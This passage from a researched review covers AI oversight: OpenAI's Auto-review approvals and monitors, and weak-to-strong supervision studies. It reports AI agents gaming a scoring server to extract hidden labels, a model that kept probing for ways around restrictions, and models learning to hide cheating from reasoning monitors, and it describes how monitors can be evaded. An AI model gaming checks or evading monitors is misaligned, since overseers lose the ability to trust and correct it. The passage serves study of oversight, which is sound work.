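Under manual approval, the user would have had to answer 720 requests instead of 3. OpenAI rounds this to stopping about 200 times less often, and notes that the ratios depend on the kind of work and on the settings. Its tests of the system gave these results:

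| What OpenAI measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Requests approved, in a sample of real internal use | 99.1% |
| All actions that went ahead, including those inside the sandbox | 99.93% |
| Artificial cases of an overeager agent that Auto-review blocked | 90.3% |
| Artificial prompt-injection cases that it blocked | 99.3% |
| Runs in a hard monitoring benchmark in which it rejected at least one action | 96.1% |

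An overeager agent causes damage while trying to help, for example by sending data to the wrong place or permanently deleting something. In a prompt injection, outside text, such as a web page the agent reads, contains instructions that conflict with the user's. The 99.3% covers three types of these attacks. When Trębacz and colleagues included other types, such as the destruction of data, the rate fell to 90.2%, mainly because Auto-review rated those cases too mild to block, and the researchers often agreed.

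The approval rates show that Auto-review seldom blocks agents' requests. They are weak evidence of safety, because almost all requests are harmless and a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. The safety rates come mostly from invented cases, because OpenAI's ordinary traffic contains too few dangerous actions to test on. About one in ten overeager actions got past the reviewer in these tests, and how often this would happen in real use depends on how often agents attempt such actions. The benchmark's scoring is also lenient, because a run counts as caught if Auto-review rejects any action in it, even if that action isn't the harmful one.

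Whether Auto-review makes a user safer depends on what that user did before. It adds a check for someone who worked in Full Access, but removes one for someone who read every request carefully, while saving that person a great deal of time. Most people probably fall somewhere in between. Trębacz and colleagues did not report how many of the same dangerous actions a tired user would have stopped, a comparison that would directly test their argument.

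OpenAI runs Auto-review on GPT-5.4 Thinking with little reasoning, although it had found that more capable models were better at spotting risks and understanding what users wanted. Trębacz and colleagues warned that the system does not guarantee security. OpenAI's own testers had found ways to mislead it, which the company was working to fix. To discourage an agent from probing for weak spots, the system stops a run after repeated refusals. It cannot protect against a model that deliberately hides its aims, because such a model could make a request that looks harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox, which Auto-review does not check. For those cases, Trębacz and colleagues pointed to other methods, including chain-of-thought monitoring.

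OpenAI has published Auto-review's code, so outsiders can examine it more closely than they could CriticGPT. By the end of April 2026, Auto-review accounted for most of the company's own use of the Codex desktop app. Trębacz and colleagues hoped that agents would eventually have the same permissions as employees. They described this as the far future, which they said in a footnote might mean late 2026.

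### Reviewing a whole run

A reviewer that judges one request at a time can approve every step of a plan that it would reject as a whole. For example, an agent asked to save space in a shared folder might move a large file to a temporary location and later empty that location. Each step is routine on its own, but together they destroy a colleague's work.

OpenAI met this problem in mid-2026, during limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes unwanted behaviour that its pre-release tests had missed. Earlier models usually stopped when they reached a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. OpenAI paused access to the model and rebuilt its safeguards.

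The new safeguards include a monitor that follows the whole run as it happens and looks for signs that the model is getting around a user's limits or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and lets the work continue if it was a false alarm. OpenAI also trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs, because forgetting them had caused some of the problems, and wrote new tests based on earlier failures.

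OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. It restored limited access, and after several weeks it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

This evidence is encouraging but thin. OpenAI built the safeguards in response to these failures and tested them on the same situations, much as it had tested CriticGPT on bugs from the same process as its training data. The model also did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays, so some of the improvement may be chance. OpenAI had made the first version of the monitor deliberately cautious and was adjusting it to interrupt people less. The code reviewer involved the same trade-off between catching problems and raising false alarms, but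 a long agent run may contain thousands of steps, and each false alarm stops all of the work.

### Monitoring inside the company

OpenAI also monitors its employees' coding agents. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, described an early system that OpenAI disclosed in March. After each session ended, GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed it, including the agent's reasoning and tool use, for behaviour that conflicted with the user's intentions or the company's rules, and passed suspicious cases to people. OpenAI reported that the monitor had flagged everything employees noticed on their own, as well as other cases. Employees report only what they happen to see, so matching them is a modest standard, and a system that reviews finished sessions can't prevent harm during them.

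By October the system had several layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. Activation probes are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. Pachocki had hoped to add this kind of monitor.

The usual reason for such layers is that people can examine only a few cases. For example, if 100 of 100,000 sessions involve real misbehaviour, a reviewer that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest produces 1,094 reports, fewer than one in ten of them real. If an agent then investigates each report, keeps 95% of the real ones and dismisses 95% of the false ones, people receive about 140 reports, nearly two-thirds of them real. But about ten bad sessions escape instead of five, because the agent dismisses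 about five real cases and never sees the five that the reviewer missed.

When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, it had about 1,300 agent transcripts to read, many of them millions of tokens long. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR had AI models do much of the reading, at a cost of roughly $400,000. METR repeatedly had to ask OpenAI for more capacity, which rose from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million by the end. It was still unsure whether its AI assistants were describing the other agents' behaviour correctly.

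OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which AI auditors caught about 98% of reward hacking in agents' logs. They also caught 71% to 81% of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), though all of the sandbagging cases were artificial. They raised about 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so only 40% of their reports were correct. That share would be lower still in everyday traffic, where misbehaviour is presumably much rarer than in a test. This account is second-hand, but it fits the pattern in OpenAI's own work, where AI reviewers catch most of the problems researchers plant and people have to sort through the reports.

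OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits samples of its current internal traffic, and has testers try to defeat the monitors. The audits matter most for finding unknown kinds of failure, because someone has already noticed every recorded incident. The company also discusses how to monitor agents without giving them a reason to hide misbehaviour. Baker and colleagues found that a model penalised for its written reasoning learned to cheat without revealing it there. A model trained on the verdicts of a code or action reviewer could similarly learn to hide cheating in its code or actions.

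OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes monitoring as one of several protections, which vary with the stage of a model's life. During research, the company keeps models in sandboxes. During internal use, it tests their alignment and monitors their behaviour closely. After release, it tries to protect against misuse by people and misbehaviour by the models.

On 3 December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) grouped the company's methods for judging whether a model is aligned:

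- Static evaluations are fixed sets of tests for known risks. They may not reflect real use, and a model may recognise that it is being tested.
- Monitoring during training and internal use looks at what models do in practice. OpenAI lists deployment simulation, which imitates real use, in the same group.
- Adversarial auditing is a stress test that actively looks for bad behaviour.

AI reviewers can help with all the methods OpenAI names, since a person cannot read every answer to a large test or every agent session. None of these methods tests whether people judge AI output more accurately with an AI's help. McAleese and colleagues tried to measure this in 2024, but the result was inconclusive.

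## Weak-to-strong research after the team broke up (2024–2026)

Weak-to-strong research starts from a supervisor that is often wrong, whereas OpenAI's code reviewers and monitors depend on one that can recognise a fault. OpenAI appears to have published nothing on weak-to-strong supervision after the conference version of the original paper in 2024. The work continued at universities and at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which hired at least three of the paper's authors.

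### What OpenAI published

Web searches and a search of research preprints from July 2024 onwards found no follow-up by OpenAI to its earlier weak-to-strong work. The front page of OpenAI's alignment blog, *Research and Releases*, lists none either, though it is not a full index. A member of OpenAI's alignment team wrote in *Announcing*, a forum post about the blog's launch, that the company's safety research was often too short or informal for its main website, so some weak-to-strong experiments may have gone unpublished.

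OpenAI has come closest to describing such a method in a product with GPT-4.5, its largest model when it came out in February 2025. According to the *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), the company had developed "new, scalable alignment techniques" for training larger and more powerful models with data derived from smaller ones. OpenAI credited these techniques with making GPT-4.5 easier to steer, better at understanding nuance and more natural in conversation. In the release post, *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), it described them as new supervision techniques, which it had combined with RLHF and training on example answers. It hoped they would help align more capable models in future.

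This resembles weak-to-strong supervision in that a smaller model helps to train a larger one, and OpenAI gave a similar long-term purpose. But "data derived from smaller models" could mean, for example, that a smaller model wrote sample conversations, chose between pairs of answers, or produced answers that people then corrected. OpenAI also had an ordinary financial reason to use a smaller model, because GPT-4.5 was expensive to run and a smaller model could produce training data more cheaply.

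A smaller model can also be the stronger one. On the 2024 problems from AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, o3-mini scored 87.3% and GPT-4.5 scored 36.7%. Data from a small reasoning model could therefore have been better than GPT-4.5's own work on some subjects. OpenAI reported that testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o in about 57% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the set of questions, but GPT-4.5 also had more pretraining, which could explain much of that preference. OpenAI did not report how well the smaller model did and how well GPT-4.5 did after learning from it, which it would have needed to do to show weak-to-strong generalization.

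The release post's many listed contributors include Adrien Ecoffet, who co-wrote the 2023 weak-to-strong paper. This is only slight evidence of a connection, since the post does not state what he worked on. OpenAI may have used a technique derived from the paper's method, but the description OpenAI gave fits several more ordinary techniques equally well.

### Where the authors went

Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024, the month he left OpenAI, to work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who worked on the weak-to-strong paper and led the prover–verifier paper, co-authored both 2026 Anthropic studies described below.

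Burns also worked at Anthropic. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the US Commerce Department chose him to lead its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI safety organisation, but gave the job to Chris Fall while Burns was completing the hiring process.

Baker, Gao and Joglekar kept publishing at OpenAI, but their papers were about monitoring and confessions. This suggests that weak-to-strong research lost several of its main researchers, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI had already decided to give the work less attention.

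### AI agents that do weak-to-strong research

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues in which AI agents tried to improve weak-to-strong training. The researchers gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the single goal of raising the performance gap recovered (PGR). The weak supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. In 2023 OpenAI had usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on this kind of task.

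Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a best PGR of 0.23. The agents then proposed ideas, wrote code, trained models and shared their findings on a forum. They had no labels for the test questions, but could send predictions to a remote server that returned a PGR score. After five days and a combined 800 hours of work, their best method reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

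The agents made much faster progress when each started with a different, vague direction. Without these directions, they soon settled on similar ideas, such as having the student train on its own predictions. A fixed workflow hurt their performance because it made them start full training runs before testing ideas with little compute.

One of their better methods, with a PGR of 0.78, combines the weak label with what the strong model already believes. It asks the untrained strong model to compare the two answers in several ways, estimates how reliable the weak supervisor is on that kind of question, and then calculates a corrected label. In a simplified version, suppose the weak supervisor prefers answer B. If p is the strong model's probability that A is better and q is the chance that the supervisor is right, the corrected probability that A is better is

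p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

If the strong model gives A an 80% chance and the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the corrected chance of A is 73%, so the student learns to prefer A despite the supervisor's label. If the supervisor is right 90% of the time, the corrected chance is 31%, and the student mostly follows the label. The method trains the student on these corrected labels, uses the student's new predictions to re-estimate the supervisor's reliability, and repeats.

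Wen and colleagues allowed a wider range of methods than the original paper did, including methods that don't rely on generalization. EleutherAI had tried some similar techniques, such as relabelling and classifiers on the model's internal activity, with little success. The agents' results suggest that such techniques can work on preference data if someone tries enough versions.

### How far the agents' methods carried over

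The researchers applied two of the agents' methods to new tasks, allowing changes to the settings but not the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the better one reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking maths answers and 0.47 on checking code. The other reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code, because it relied on the strong model's untrained judgement, which was poor there.

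The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by only half a point, which could have been due to chance. Anthropic described the method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the label-correcting method above, which scored well below the best one. Another of the agents' methods might therefore have worked.

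The formula helps explain the failure. Wen and colleagues found that the base model's preferences on the production data were too weak to correct many labels. If the base model gives A a 52% chance and the supervisor, who is right 60% of the time, prefers B, the corrected probability for A is 42%. The student still learns to prefer B, much as it would have from the original label. The researchers had asked the base model to choose between A and B immediately, and thought that letting it reason first might produce a stronger signal.

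The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. On the maths task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct and ignored the weak supervisor. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some used the scoring server to recover hidden labels by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score went up. If a test has 1,000 questions and the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 10 percentage points, correcting one answer raises the PGR by 0.01, which is enough to reveal the label.

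Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. But the agents could still submit unlimited predictions and select whatever happened to do well on the test, so the score of 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. The results on new tasks are better evidence. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the two researchers tuned existing methods, while the nine agents had far more working time and could invent new ones. The experiment shows that agents can search very effectively when they have a reliable score to measure their progress, but such a score would not be available in real oversight of a superhuman model.

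Wen and colleagues could still understand the agents' methods and needed much less time to check them than to invent them. They expected this to change if developers rewarded agents only for results, and suggested "legibility training" as a remedy. The prover–verifier work that Kirchner had led at OpenAI had the same aim.

### From weak labels to known alignment failures

A later Anthropic study moved from weak labels to problems that public tests can already measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. The agents could train a small model for about 30 minutes at a time, and a separate program then scored it on three to five benchmarks.

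The score was the geometric mean, across benchmarks, of the share of the gap to a perfect result that a method closed. For example, a method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gaps would score 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%. A method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero. The program also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The best methods improved all ten behaviours and beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. They still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These tests are stronger than those the first study ran on its main task, although the researchers used the hidden benchmark to choose which leading method to test on larger models.

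To make the methods easier to check, each agent had to write a short paper explaining its idea and training data before it saw any results. One AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another checked that the paper matched the code. Anthropic then had Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 of the agents' transcripts and found attempts to cheat in 39 of them, or 2.4%. The agents also ran on Opus 4.8, so this review may have missed some attempts. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that the review had caught most of them because Opus 4.8 still tended to reveal such plans in its reasoning.

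The agents' best methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers made proposals. On deception, Anthropic reported that the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%, but the 85% comes from the best of many attempts by the agents, while the 20% is the average of six people's proposals. Claude's method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. People also could not test and revise their ideas, and Chen and colleagues did not treat the result as a direct comparison.

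Anthropic's final test came closer to weak-to-strong supervision. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 look for ways to train an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 methods and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Its best method used just over 2,000 training examples.

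Here the weaker model designed the training and benchmarks measured whether it had worked, whereas in the original weak-to-strong experiments the weaker model's flawed judgements were the training signal. Sonnet's success suggests that a weaker model can help align a stronger one when good tests exist, which is a much easier condition than in the original experiments. Anthropic acknowledged that the ten failures were narrow and that it had not tested whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

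### Using the weak model as a critic

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues at Rutgers University (2026) tried to make the weak supervisor's job easier by having it criticise the strong model's answer instead of providing the right answer or judging which of two was better. The weak model might only point out that the answer missed a condition or that a special case needed checking. The strong model then reads the criticism and revises its answer, whereas CriticGPT gave its criticism to a person.

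In the first experiments, the strong model answered a question, the weak model criticised the answer, and the strong model tried again. The strong model was Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, and the critic was a 3.8-billion-parameter version. The researchers tested them on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and IFEval, which measures whether a model follows precise instructions. The figures below show how often at least one of 16 final answers was correct.

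| Condition | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| No critique or revision | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| Revision after the weak model's critiques | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| Revision after a deliberately bad choice of critique | 83.3% | 88.0% |

For the last row, Jin and colleagues chose a critique that had led the model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one, and reused it for all the answers. This removed the benefit on the science questions, so the quality of the critique mattered there. On IFEval, the model still did much better than with no revision. Much of that gain may come from having a second attempt, but the researchers did not test revision without a critique.

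They also tested a pair of reasoning models on 60 AIME problems. The critic solved only 40% of them on its first try, yet with its comments the stronger model's score rose from 71.7% to 75%, a gain of two problems that could easily be chance.

The researchers then trained the strong model to improve without a critic present:

1. The strong model writes eight answers to each question, and the weak model criticises them.
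2. The strong model revises each answer. The researchers keep a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful.
3. They compare the probabilities that the strong model assigns to each next word with and without the critique in view. Training moves the second set of probabilities towards the first.
4. The improved model writes new answers, and the process repeats.

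On IFEval, average accuracy rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%. On 121 held-out science questions, it rose from 38.2% to 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. The peaks are optimistic estimates because the researchers used the same questions to track progress and report results.

The second step also weakens the claim that the weak model alone provides the supervision, because checking whether the revised answer is correct requires a trusted answer or some other reliable test. The method can't filter the critiques this way without such a check, and a developer who has one could reward correct answers directly. Jin and colleagues did not report a PGR or train another copy on the weak model's labels, so their results don't show that criticism is a better training signal than labels.

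### Other follow-ups

Other groups took up problems that the 2023 paper left open. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) addresses strong students' tendency to learn their supervisor's mistakes. Discarding doubtful labels also tends to lower the quality of the remaining questions, so students do worse on hard ones. The paper's two-stage method improves both the labels and the questions, and it reached a PGR of up to 100% for some models on maths problems.

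*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) extended the idea from short answers to reasoning by training strong models on long solutions written by much weaker ones, which substantially improved their general reasoning. Another group repeated the weak-to-strong set-up with newer open models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) and found larger gains on tasks where the supervisor and student were less similar. This suggests that a student learns more from a supervisor whose knowledge and weaknesses differ from its own.

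By May 2026, weak-to-strong research included studies of image models, debate, groups of supervisors and the mathematical theory of the effect, all cited in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Jin and colleagues, 2026). Jin and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper that found strong models can behave well on requests the supervisor understands and remain misaligned on those it does not. Leike had feared something similar when he warned about a "leap of faith" on tasks that nobody can check. A high average PGR could hide this failure if the supervisor understood most of the test questions.

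### OpenAI's different question about generalization

OpenAI kept studying generalization, which Pachocki called "the fundamental challenge of AI alignment" in September 2026. He was concerned with whether a model's values hold in situations unlike its training, including when the model believes nobody is supervising it. He did not mention weak-to-strong supervision.

The two questions require different experiments. Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 medical conversations. The developer could study weak supervision by having a weaker model grade 300 of them wrongly, then testing whether the trained model still gives good medical answers. The developer would study the spread of good behaviour by grading all 1,000 as accurately as possible, then testing whether the model also becomes more honest about law or computer code. A model could succeed in one experiment and fail in the other.

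In June 2026, OpenAI reported an experiment of the latter kind in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote realistic conversations that tested traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. They added a small amount of this material to an ordinary reinforcement learning run and compared the result with a model that had the same starting point and amount of training but none of the new material.

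The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 other benchmarks, including tests of deception, reward hacking and health. If the training had no effect, scores should have improved on about half of the benchmarks, so this result is unlikely to be chance, even though some of the tests overlap. The count does not show how large the improvements were.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also ran two stricter tests. When they removed all health and science conversations from the training, the model still improved on health benchmarks that used criteria written by doctors. When they trained only on health conversations, the model became less prone to deception and reward hacking. Earlier research had found that bad behaviour can spread too, as models that learned to give bad medical advice became misaligned more generally. If behaviour spreads easily, a consistent grading mistake could also spread,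 so good supervision matters more.

The trained model was also harder to push into harmful behaviour with hostile prompts, but responded to prompts for helpful health advice about as well as the comparison model. It resisted harmful further training better than another model, but that model had received no reinforcement learning. The researchers acknowledged they could not yet separate the effect of the traits from that of reinforcement learning in general.

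An earlier OpenAI experiment, published in March 2026 as *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, was less successful. It tested whether stories about well-behaved AI could make a model behave better. The researchers trained one copy of a model the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, on 230,000 documents in which AI systems chose the right action. They trained a second copy on documents in which AI systems chose the wrong action, and a third copy skipped this stage. All three then received the same reasoning training and no safety training.

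The documents had the expected effect, though a small one, on multiple-choice questions close to their subject. In more realistic conversations, the copy trained on bad examples did about as well as the one trained on good examples, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. The researchers suggested that both sets of documents may simply have made the topic of alignment more prominent to the model. All three copies had about the same average scores when they worked as agents.

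OpenAI described these as early negative results for one kind of document and was still interested in other versions, such as using more text or training at an earlier stage. It also said future experiments should check whether such documents make a model better at recognising tests, which could raise its scores without improving its behaviour elsewhere.
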